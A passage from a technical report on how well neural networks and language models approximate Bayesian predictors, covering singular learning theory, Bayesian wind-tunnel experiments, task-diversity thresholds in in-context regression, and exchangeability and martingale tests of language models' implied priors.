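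This is convincing for the images but cannot explain the disagreement over film reviews. Wenzel and colleagues say that their film-review model used no such techniques and had a proper likelihood, yet they still found that cold posteriors did best. The two studies used different priors and samplers for that task. Izmailov and colleagues found that the variance of the prior mattered little over a wide range, which would suggest that the difference in samplers caused the disagreement, but Wenzel and colleagues had checked their sampler and it passed.

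Later work has not settled on one cause. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify, and that dataset curation, another proposed cause, explains only part of it. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that temperature doesn't affect predictions when several conditions hold, including a large sample. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with little data, so the large-sample condition fails at first.

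Two papers from 2026 describe the debate differently. According to *Position* (2026), much of the effect came from augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, and the posterior was not a flawed target. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still lists competing explanations, including a misspecified model that overestimates the noise in the labels. It also cites a finding that the effect depends on the architecture and that removing augmentation does not eliminate it in every model.

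The posterior over weights can evidently be a very good predictor, at least on data like the training data. That is a reason to approximate it deliberately, though Izmailov and colleagues present their sampler as a tool for studying the posterior rather than a practical method. But predicting well doesn't make the posterior an accurate description of what SGD does.

### Singular learning theory

Even if we use the posterior only as an idealized model of training, we can ask which solutions it favours. A quadratic approximation to the loss works poorly for this, because many weight settings in a neural network compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the output. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without effect. The loss is then flat in some directions, and the usual formulas fail because they assume it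 curves in every direction. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, covers such models.

The theory measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. Near a solution, the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the solution's take up a share of the prior that is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If moving a single weight by w adds w² to the loss, the good region has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If it adds w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary model with d weights, where the loss is quadratic in every direction around the solution, λ = d/2, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

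After n examples, the posterior weight of a setting falls by a factor of about exp(−nε) if its loss is ε above the minimum. The settings that still matter are therefore those within about 1/n of it, and their share of the prior is roughly n^(−λ). Let L be the average loss of the solution on the training data. Minus the logarithm of the posterior weight of the whole region is then, up to a constant shared by all regions,

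free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *You Are What You Eat* to compare a simple solution with a more accurate one.

Suppose the accurate solution's loss is 0.01 nats per example lower than the simple solution's, but its λ is 20 higher. The simple solution has the higher posterior probability as long as 0.01n is less than 20 log n, which holds until n is about 19,800. At 5,000 examples, the simple solution is ahead by 120 nats, or odds of about e^120 to one. The odds reverse abruptly, from about 1,100 to one for the simple solution at 19,000 examples to about 1,500 to one against it at 20,600.

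The crossing point is only approximate, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. A difference of 10 nats in those terms would move it by about 1,100 examples. The colour and shape rules of Marty and colleagues, in an earlier section, change places for a similar reason, but the complexity penalty there was a fixed number of bits, whereas here it grows with log n.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define AI alignment as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. They conclude that even if the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, the posterior may give more probability to a simpler, unintended behaviour that fits slightly worse. The learning coefficient also depends on the process that generates the data, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

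### What connects the theory to SGD

The free energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows, whereas in SGD the training set is usually fixed and the number of steps grows. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that the weights SGD tends toward at a given step resemble those the posterior favors at some sample size, and that this sample size increases during training. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights under the posterior.

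Their evidence is that experiments guided by the theory have been informative. For example, small transformer language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text and match nested brackets. We would expect this order if training moved from solutions with low λ to solutions with higher λ and lower loss. But any learner that picked up the most common and easiest patterns first would probably show a similar order, so these stages give only modest support to the hypothesis.

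Researchers estimate λ in trained networks by running a Langevin sampler near the trained weights. The estimate shows how much volume surrounds the solution that SGD found, but not whether SGD found it because of that volume. No single posterior can account for the effects of batch size and learning rate described in the previous section.

### An error bound without independent data

Singular learning theory usually assumes that all examples are independent draws from one distribution, so its results mostly don't apply to a network that trains on outdoor photographs of animals and then has to classify indoor ones. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for Bayesian learning over weights that doesn't need this assumption. The bound extends the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) from the second section by replacing the single hypothesis with a region of weight space.

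The labels are binary, the inputs can come from anywhere, and the prior is uniform over a box in weight space, though other priors work too. Pick any weight setting w\* for comparison. Let A be the set of settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w\* for every possible input and label. If A makes up a share V of the prior, define C(w\*, ε) = log₂(1/V), the number of bits needed to locate w\* to that precision. The proof has three steps:

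1. The Bayesian predictor's probability for all N labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that the individual weight settings give them. Leaving out every setting outside A can only lower this total.
2. Each setting in A gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w\* gives it, and so gives all N labels together at least 2^(−Nε) times as much.
3. The Bayesian predictor's probability is therefore at least V · 2^(−Nε) times that of w\*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

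loss of the Bayesian predictor ≤ loss of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + Nε.

If C is 1,000 bits at ε = 0.001, the predictor loses at most 1,100 bits more than w\* over 100,000 labels, or 0.011 bits per label. For the threshold neuron, weight settings with 3/8 of the prior probability compute "always 1" exactly, so C is 1.4 bits at ε = 0.

Like the earlier loss bound for mixtures, this one doesn't require the truth to be in the class and doesn't cover a single network trained with SGD. It also limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. A predictor that did well on a long series of outdoor photographs could still lose most of the 1,000 bits on the first few hundred indoor ones.

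The size of C for a real network is an open question. Bushnaq suggests estimating it with the Langevin sampling that researchers use for λ. He expects C to be smaller than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, which requires a good match only on average over the training distribution. This looks like a slip, because if w\* gives the true label probabilities, any setting that matches it on every input also matches it on average. A is therefore the smaller set, and C is at least as large as the quantity in singular learning theory.

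### Is a prior over weights like a prior over programs?

The bound has the same form as the one for Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all programs (discussed in a later section). Bushnaq asks how similar the two priors are. To make the comparison fair, he considers a universal machine with limited memory and running time, and states two conjectures.

The first is that a mixture over programs does nearly as well as any network:

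loss of program mixture ≤ loss of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + bits to describe the architecture + a rounding term.

The second reverses the roles. For any program p that the machine can run, with shortest description K(p),

loss of network mixture ≤ loss of p + K(p) + bits to encode the machine in the weights + Nε.

If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than switching programming languages. Bushnaq guesses that something like the first is true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any precision. He thinks the second is generally false, because many architectures cannot simulate such a machine. His definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over their coefficients acts much like a prior over programs.

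The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate the machine, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it for such transformers. A network has to run the program correctly whatever values its unused weights take, and his constructions needed extra bits to ensure this. The extra bits left K(p) multiplied by a factor greater than one.

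The second conjecture matters more for the theorems in this report, because it would put a lower bound on the prior weight that a network gives to each program's predictions. Even a small extra factor in the exponent would weaken some of them. If the factor were 1.1, a program of 1,000 bits would have a weight of about 2^(−1,100) instead of 2^(−1,000). A predictor would lose at most another 100 bits in total, but the cautious imitator's threshold α, which has to be below the prior weight of the truth, would have to be about 10^30 times smaller.

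## Testing a trained sequence model against a known Bayesian predictor

A trained network is easier to test than the training process discussed in the last three sections, because the network's candidate prior is the distribution of tasks in its training data, which an experimenter can choose. A *task* is whatever generates a sequence and stays fixed throughout it, such as the coin in the first section. If the tasks are simple enough, we can calculate the exact Bayesian predictions and compare them with the network's.

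### Why the mixture minimizes the log loss

Suppose that each training sequence comes from a new task drawn from a known prior. Let B(x | c) be the posterior predictive probability of the next symbol x after the context c, which is the sequence so far. Let Q(x | c) be the network's probability. The network's log loss on x splits into two parts:

−log Q(x | c) = −log B(x | c) + log [B(x | c) / Q(x | c)].

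Among all sequences that begin with c, the next symbol is x with frequency B(x | c), because the tasks come from the prior that B uses. Averaging over next symbols therefore turns the first part into the entropy of B's prediction and the second into a KL divergence:

expected log loss of Q = entropy of B + KL(B ‖ Q).

The network cannot change the entropy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q and B are identical, so the mixture has the lowest expected loss. In the drawer example, the mixture's prediction after two heads has an entropy of 0.93 bits. A network that predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, which is 0.07 bits more than the mixture's. With squared error instead of log loss, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

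Three further conditions have to hold before we can expect training to produce the mixture:

1. **Capacity.** Some setting of the weights must come close to computing the mixture's predictions.
2. **Data.** The identity concerns expected loss over the whole distribution. On a finite set of sequences, a network can get a lower loss by memorizing them.
3. **Optimization.** Training must find weights close to the minimum.

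Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the Bayesian conclusion only in the limit of infinite capacity and training data. Fan also notes that the ideal predictor ignores the order of examples when order carries no information. A transformer has to learn to do this because its input includes each symbol's position.

Even if all three conditions hold, the identity gives no information about contexts that never occur in training, and little about rare ones. If the network's KL divergence is 10 bits in a context that comes up once in a million, this adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss.

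An experimenter chooses a prior over tasks, trains a network on sequences drawn from it, fixes the weights, and compares the network's probabilities with B's on new sequences. If these come from the training prior, the comparison shows how close the network came to the minimum expected loss. Sequences from other sources test whether the network still matches B where training gave it little or no feedback. B may not have the lowest loss on those sources, so a network can have a lower loss than B there without being more Bayesian.

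### Early work on agents, language models and tables

In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested this idea on recurrent networks trained on many prediction and bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, so a Bayes-optimal agent must judge when an uncertain option is worth trying, as well as make predictions. The trained agents behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones, and the two kinds of agent had similar enough internal states that one could approximately simulate the other.

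Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied the Bayesian account to language models in 2021. They treated training documents as coming from a mixture of hidden concepts, and in-context learning as inference about which concept produced the prompt. As *Learning Source Structure* notes, their guarantees are asymptotic and apply to a construction made of *hidden Markov models*. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities. This work made the account plausible for language models but did not quantify how far a given model would be from the mixture.

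Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method, the *prior-data fitted network*. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) describe how it works in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. The user first specifies the intended prior in full, then generates many synthetic datasets from it and trains a transformer to predict a missing label from the rest of each dataset. The trained network takes a real dataset as input and returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution in one pass.

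According to Kang and colleagues, Müller's group found that the network's 95% intervals for Gaussian process regression were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. In Kang and colleagues' own example, which used house prices in Sacramento, the network closely followed a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby houses in the data. They also prove that attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, can approximate the predictive mean and variance with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The proof supports the capacity condition, but it doesn't establish that training finds weights that perform this calculation.

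### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tests called "Bayesian wind tunnels". Each has an exactly known posterior and far too many possible tasks for a network to memorize. In one test, each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, drawn at random from about 2.4 × 10^18 possibilities. The network sees input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. No output occurs twice, so after 12 pairs the correct prediction is uniform over the 8 unused outputs, with an entropy of 3 bits.

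The entropy of a 2.67-million-weight transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. Entropy measures only how spread out a prediction is, so a network that spread its probability evenly over the wrong eight outputs could still match the exact entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the mixture's. It was about 0.0008 nats on new inputs, so the predictions themselves were close.

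A second test uses a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states for each sequence. A header gives the model's probabilities, so the network has to track the hidden state but doesn't have to infer how the states behave. A transformer trained on 20-step sequences had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

A variant of this transformer without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. Both networks were close to the mixture at the training length, but only the original stayed close on longer sequences. This is consistent with the log-loss identity, since training never included longer sequences.

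Agarwal and colleagues also compared four architectures. Mamba and LSTMs both read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. In Mamba, a newer design, the current input controls how the summary changes. The multilayer perceptron received the whole context at once. In the task in the table's last column, the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and must then return the partner of a given symbol.

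| Architecture | Mapping task, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov task, entropy error (bits) | Recall task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The LSTM did well on the mapping task, where it only needs to record which outputs have appeared, but failed on the other two. The multilayer perceptron failed on all three. Training on the right distribution is therefore not enough to make a network approximate the mixture, because the result also depends on the architecture and the task.

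The ranking of the two best architectures, Mamba and the transformer, is less certain. On the hidden Markov task, the transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the specially tuned transformer, although both had about 2.7 million weights. Different tuning could easily eliminate Mamba's lead.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In these tests, the kind of task is known in advance. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) requires the network to infer the kind of task as well. Half of the sequences use a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around after 16 values. The other half use any one-to-one mapping of the 16 values. There are only 16 rotations but about 2 × 10^13 mappings, so three input-output pairs that fit a rotation raise the posterior probability that the sequence uses one from 0.5 to 0.995.

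With ordinary numbers as symbols, a transformer with 2.8 million weights had an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million had 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, assigning them afresh for every sequence and putting a key at the start. An exact Bayesian would predict just as well as before, but the small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. A transformer with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-weight network for much longer didn't help either.

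The error was only 0.009 bits when the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings in all sequences, so the symbols themselves were not the problem. A separate network learned to read the changing key perfectly. Another network, trained to read the key and then add, reached only 18.6% accuracy. Training evidently failed to find weights that combine the two steps.

The networks that failed still learned that outputs never repeat. Their predictions therefore resemble those of a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over all mappings, which gives the 16 rotations a combined weight of about 8 × 10^−13 instead of 0.5. On a full sequence from a rotation, this predictor loses about 39 bits more than the correct mixture. Training did not remove this extra loss, even though half of the training sequences came from rotations.

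Networks can choose between kinds of rule when they only need to compare symbols within the sequence. Dalal and colleagues tested mappings that swap symbols in pairs, so that if A maps to B then B maps to A. Even with new symbols for every sequence, the error was 0.009 bits. They also tested large commercial language models, whose errors were about 55 times those of a network trained for the task. They consider this ratio rough because they could see only the five most probable outputs or a few samples.

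### Sources with hidden structure

*Learning Source Structure* measures how much a network gains from the right prior by comparing two transformers, one trained on coins with heads-probability 0.2 or 0.8 and the other on coins of every bias from 0 to 1. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian mixtures for these two priors was 2.290 bits, so the networks had acquired different priors, with almost exactly the expected effect on loss.

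A harder test uses sixteen symbols that stand for pairs of values. The two values in a pair change independently, each with probabilities that depend only on its own current value. The code that assigns symbols to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence, so a predictor has to work out which symbols share a value. After 1,024 symbols, the expected extra loss compared with knowing the true source was:

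| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 0.038 |
| Bayesian mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer networks did no better than a Bayesian predictor with a less structured prior, much like the networks that missed the rotations. Here, though, the eight-layer networks did better. They also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of more training.

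The most informative test for our purposes uses a source outside the hypothesis class. Transformers trained on pairs with a fixed code received sequences with the 64 symbols shuffled. The mixture considers only sources whose two parts change independently under the original code, so it can never learn the shuffled source. In one version of the test, its predicted long-run extra loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits per symbol for the exact mixture and 2.309 for the transformer. The transformer thus reproduced the mixture's failure on a source outside the hypothesis class, as well as its success on sources within it.

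These experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters. *Learning Source Structure* also cautions that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss doesn't show that a network computes a posterior internally, so these results don't provide the individual posterior weights that the cautious imitator and the harm guardrail need.

### The task-diversity threshold

So far, nearly every training sequence has come from a newly drawn task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead reuses a fixed set of M tasks. Each task is a list w of eight numbers, drawn once from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each example pairs a list x of eight random inputs with an output y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains 16 examples from the same task.

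The memorizing and generalizing predictors from the first section both have exact formulas here. The memorizing predictor, with a prior of 1/M on each training task, estimates w by averaging the training tasks with weights proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of the task so far) / 2σ²).

The generalizing predictor uses the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. Its estimate is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

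where X and y contain the examples so far and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as ridge regression.

Suppose each task is defined by one number, w, and the training tasks are w = −1 and w = 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the memorizing predictor estimates w as 0.96 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.40. After 16 identical examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. If the data come from a new task with w = 0.5, only the ridge regression estimate is close to the true value.

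The memorizing predictor minimizes the expected training loss for every finite number of training tasks M, so by the squared-error version of the log-loss argument, the transformer should match it. The transformer did match it with up to about 64 training tasks, and it performed poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor did.

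Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more sequences per task. This made them less like ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but more like it when there were 32,768 or more, even though one would expect more sequences per task to favour memorization. The threshold therefore lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, the networks did almost as well on new tasks as a predictor given the Gaussian prior from the start.

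One possible explanation is that the transformer memorized the training tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues spread each training task's prior weight over a small Gaussian region and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the Bayesian predictor with this smoothed prior.

The threshold rose only to about 2^15 tasks for 16 dimensions and 2^16 for 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. The threshold also depended on the network and its training. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not move it out of that range. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. In the small transformer, adding layers or widening them raised the threshold.

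Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it does not follow from the distribution of training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* argues that the behaviour is Bayesian under a different prior. The results fit both descriptions, but the second is more useful for applying a theorem because it identifies the prior.

### Generalization that appears and then fades

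The predictor that a network more closely resembles can also change during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the regression experiment with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million weights. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the network moved first towards ridge regression and later towards the memorizing predictor, and its loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Earlier studies had found similar reversals in classification and regression.

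Carroll and colleagues use the free energy formula from the previous section, nL + λ log n, to explain why ridge regression comes first and the memorizing predictor later replaces it. Ridge regression has a higher loss L on the training tasks but a lower learning coefficient λ, so its free energy is lower when n is small and higher when n is large. Neither the memorizing predictor's lower training loss nor a simplicity bias would explain both stages alone. They support their explanation with estimates of the learning coefficient in their networks, but it still relies on the unproven assumption that later steps of SGD resemble a posterior with more data.

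*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the trade-off into a quantitative model. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. ΔK is its complexity penalty, which the paper estimates by compressing the code and data for each predictor and raising the compressed sizes to a power β. The paper fits the constants α, β and γ to some of the trained networks' predictions. The model predicts that a network's output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds. In linear regression, the model explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, over a wide range of training times and numbers of tasks.

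The two terms are equal when

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the time before memorization takes over. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so this time should grow faster than the number of tasks. The experiments showed this faster growth over most of the range tested. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more.

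On this account, the threshold depends mainly on training time. A network that trains on many tasks should eventually memorize them, unless the two predictors become almost identical. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks, in an experiment with balls drawn from urns. Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite trend in regression. Because the two studies used different kinds of task and finite training runs, it remains unclear whether there is a number of tasks above which a network would never memorize. In both studies, networks trained on many tasks for a limited time generalized beyond those tasks.

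### The effective prior

A trained network's effective prior is therefore the training distribution altered by the biases of training. These biases can help or harm. In the regression experiments, they extended the prior to tasks that the network had never seen, whereas the memorizing predictor gives such tasks no weight and so fails the realizability assumption. In the rotation experiments, they almost removed a class of rules that generated half of the training data. We could not have predicted which effect to expect from the training distribution alone, even knowing it exactly. For a language model, nobody even has a list of the training tasks, so researchers have to infer the prior from the model's outputs.

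A network may also combine the predictions from two priors without keeping a Bayesian mixture's limit on total loss. Suppose training gives the memorizing predictor a weight of 0.9 and the generalizing predictor 0.1. A Bayesian mixture would update these weights within each sequence, so on a new task the weight would soon shift to the generalizing predictor. The mixture's total loss would exceed that predictor's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, the weights depend only on training and stay fixed throughout a sequence. Fixed weights guarantee only that the extra loss is at most 3.3 bits per observation, or 3,300 bits over 1,000 observations. The paper fitted its model to sequences from the training tasks, so it leaves open whether networks shift these weights on a new task.

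## Recovering the prior of a model whose training distribution is unknown

We can query a language model as often as we like, even if we don't know what tasks it was trained on. If its predictions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that they come from a prior and shows how to find it.

### De Finetti's theorem

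For an exchangeable predictor of coin flips, the exact form of de Finetti's theorem is that there is one and only one distribution π over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any particular sequence with k heads in n flips,

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ).

This is a Bayesian mixture of coins with prior π, and the predictor's next-flip probabilities are the mixture's posterior predictive distribution. The theorem applies even if nobody designed the predictor this way and nothing inside it corresponds to θ. If the predictor generates an endless sequence, sampling each flip from its own prediction and adding it to the context, the fraction of heads converges to a limit θ. This limit varies from run to run, and π is its distribution.

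Exchangeability guarantees that a distribution is a mixture of coins only if it holds for sequences of every length. If an urn holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", drawing both gives heads-tails and tails-heads equal probability. Any mixture of coins that can produce these two sequences must also sometimes produce two heads or two tails, which the urn never does. Tests on a language model use finite sequences, so they can find violations of exchangeability but cannot prove that it holds.

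*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) also uses a version of the theorem for sequences in which order matters only to a limited extent. If a sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol, and if every symbol keeps recurring, then the predictor is a mixture of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The sticky predictor from the first section meets both conditions and puts all its prior weight on one chain.

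### Two tests

The most direct test is to reorder the examples in a prompt and see whether the model's prediction changes. The other test checks the *martingale property*, which requires the expected prediction to stay constant as the model adds examples it generates to the prompt.

With the drawer of three coins, the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.65 after two heads. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 0.70, and if it is tails, it falls to 0.57. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, these two predictions average 0.65. A generated flip contains no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average. The sticky predictor fails this test because after a head it predicts another with probability 0.6, but its average prediction for the flip after that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

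Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but so do some predictors that are not exchangeable. One example starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards 1 after each head and halfway towards 0 after each tail. Its expected next prediction always equals its current one, but it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.047 and tails-heads-heads a probability of 0.078. Passing the martingale test is therefore weaker evidence for a prior than passing the reordering test.

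### How language models have done

Falck and colleagues ran the first large martingale test on language models. They motivate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients, where a company uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model's forecast for patient 51 should not change, on average, if it fills in other patients first.

In their coin experiments, the models saw 50 flips and then generated more. With 25 generated flips, most models except GPT-4 stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. With 100 generated flips, models fell outside it more often. When the data were numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words.

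Falck and colleagues mostly kept the continuations short because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A failure on a long continuation may therefore be weak evidence about a single prediction.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis et al., 2025) measured how much sensitivity to the order of examples increases a model's log loss. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.5 and a model predicts 0.4 with the examples in one order and 0.6 in another. The average of the two predictions equals the Bayesian prediction, but each prediction alone has an expected log loss 0.029 bits higher. In general, the expected extra loss from using a single order is the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for not averaging.

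After 256 observations of a binary source, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a log loss 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian reference, and the 14-billion-parameter model had one 0.011 bits higher. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions before scoring them, which prevents very large losses. They conclude that the models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data but can have nearly the same log loss as such predictors.

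This is better evidence about the models' performance than about their priors. After 256 observations, any reasonable prior gives almost the same prediction as the observed frequencies. The comparison is more informative with few observations. After four observations of a four-symbol source, the models' order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequencies, which give unseen symbols no probability. They were about as close to Laplace's rule, which is also Bayesian but uses a different prior. The test therefore distinguishes the models from one simple non-Bayesian method but does not identify their prior.

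Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told each model to keep answering the same question, with its earlier answers left in the context, and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. On one example question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of this drift.

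Kim and colleagues suggest that the stable probabilities are the model's true beliefs, but their accuracy results give some reason to doubt this. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered directly and 50% when they used the frequencies from its repeated answers without the five added ones. The process evidently settled on different probabilities from those the model normally uses. They also note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a Bayesian interpretation. A model that picks an answer at random and then repeats it forever would pass both tests, with a prior that puts all its weight on certainty.

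### Tests with real evidence

Other researchers look for predictable changes in a model's beliefs as it reasons or receives new evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief. A Bayesian should have a slope of zero. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, and a negative slope indicates overreaction.

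*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that errors in measuring the beliefs bias this slope. If a measurement overstates the current belief, the next change will look too low. When the errors vary as much between cases as the true beliefs do, even a perfect Bayesian has an expected slope of −0.5.

A zero slope also requires evidence to arrive as often as the model predicts. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to many claims, only half of which are true. Even with perfect updating, the probabilities it assigns to these claims will fall on average. This test therefore cannot by itself separate a bad prior from bad updating. Tests on data the model generates avoid this problem because those data follow its predictions.

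*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how language models' beliefs changed during strategic games with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The models were approximately Bayesian in early rounds and became less so as the games went on. Kim and colleagues found the opposite order, with early drift and later stability, but their models received no new evidence, and staying stable is easier than updating correctly.

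### What a failure rules out

As the first section explained, failing an exchangeability test rules out only mixtures of hypotheses under which the observations are independent. A prior suited to text would also include hypotheses under which they are dependent, because lists often follow a pattern and people who make up "random" coin flips tend to avoid long runs.

Falck and colleagues would reply that the order of patients in a trial carries no information by design, so a model whose predictions depend on it is wrong whatever the cause. That is a good reason not to use the model in the trial. But a Bayesian who didn't know about the design could make the same mistake and would correct it as evidence of independence accumulated.

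We could test for order-dependent hypotheses directly. A mixture of Markov chains must give heads-heads-tails-heads and heads-tails-heads-heads the same probability, because both sequences start with heads and contain the same transitions. The mixture can give heads-heads-heads-tails a different probability. A model that passed this weaker test would have a prior over chains, even if it failed the test for coins.

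Chlon and colleagues found evidence that some order effects are instead a by-product of how transformers represent position. In a prediction task where order didn't matter, they restarted Qwen2.5's position numbering at each example. This cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 and raised the log loss only from 0.616 to 0.636. In another task, where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, which suggests the model had been using position to make its predictions. A small transformer they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every order, but its design guaranteed this.

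In the first task, the order effects look more like noise than a belief that order matters. A theorem would have to treat them as approximation error, because no one could usefully describe a prior that included them.

### Matching predictions does not identify a prior

Even for a perfectly exchangeable predictor, a limited set of predictions is compatible with many priors. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ under the prior, so predictions for up to n flips determine only the averages of θ, θ², …, θⁿ.

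Two different priors over a coin's heads-probability, θ, can be almost indistinguishable on short sequences. One is uniform, and the other is split equally between two values, about 0.211 and 0.789. Both give an average of 1/2 for θ, 1/3 for θ² and 1/4 for θ³, so they assign the same probability to every sequence of up to three flips. After three heads, the uniform prior gives another head a probability of 0.80, and the two-value prior gives it 0.78. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.79. With enough flips, the uniform prior's predictions approach the true θ of any coin, whereas the two-value prior's do so only if θ is one of its two values. A test with short prompts would therefore hardly distinguish the priors, even though only the uniform one satisfies the realizability assumption for most coins.

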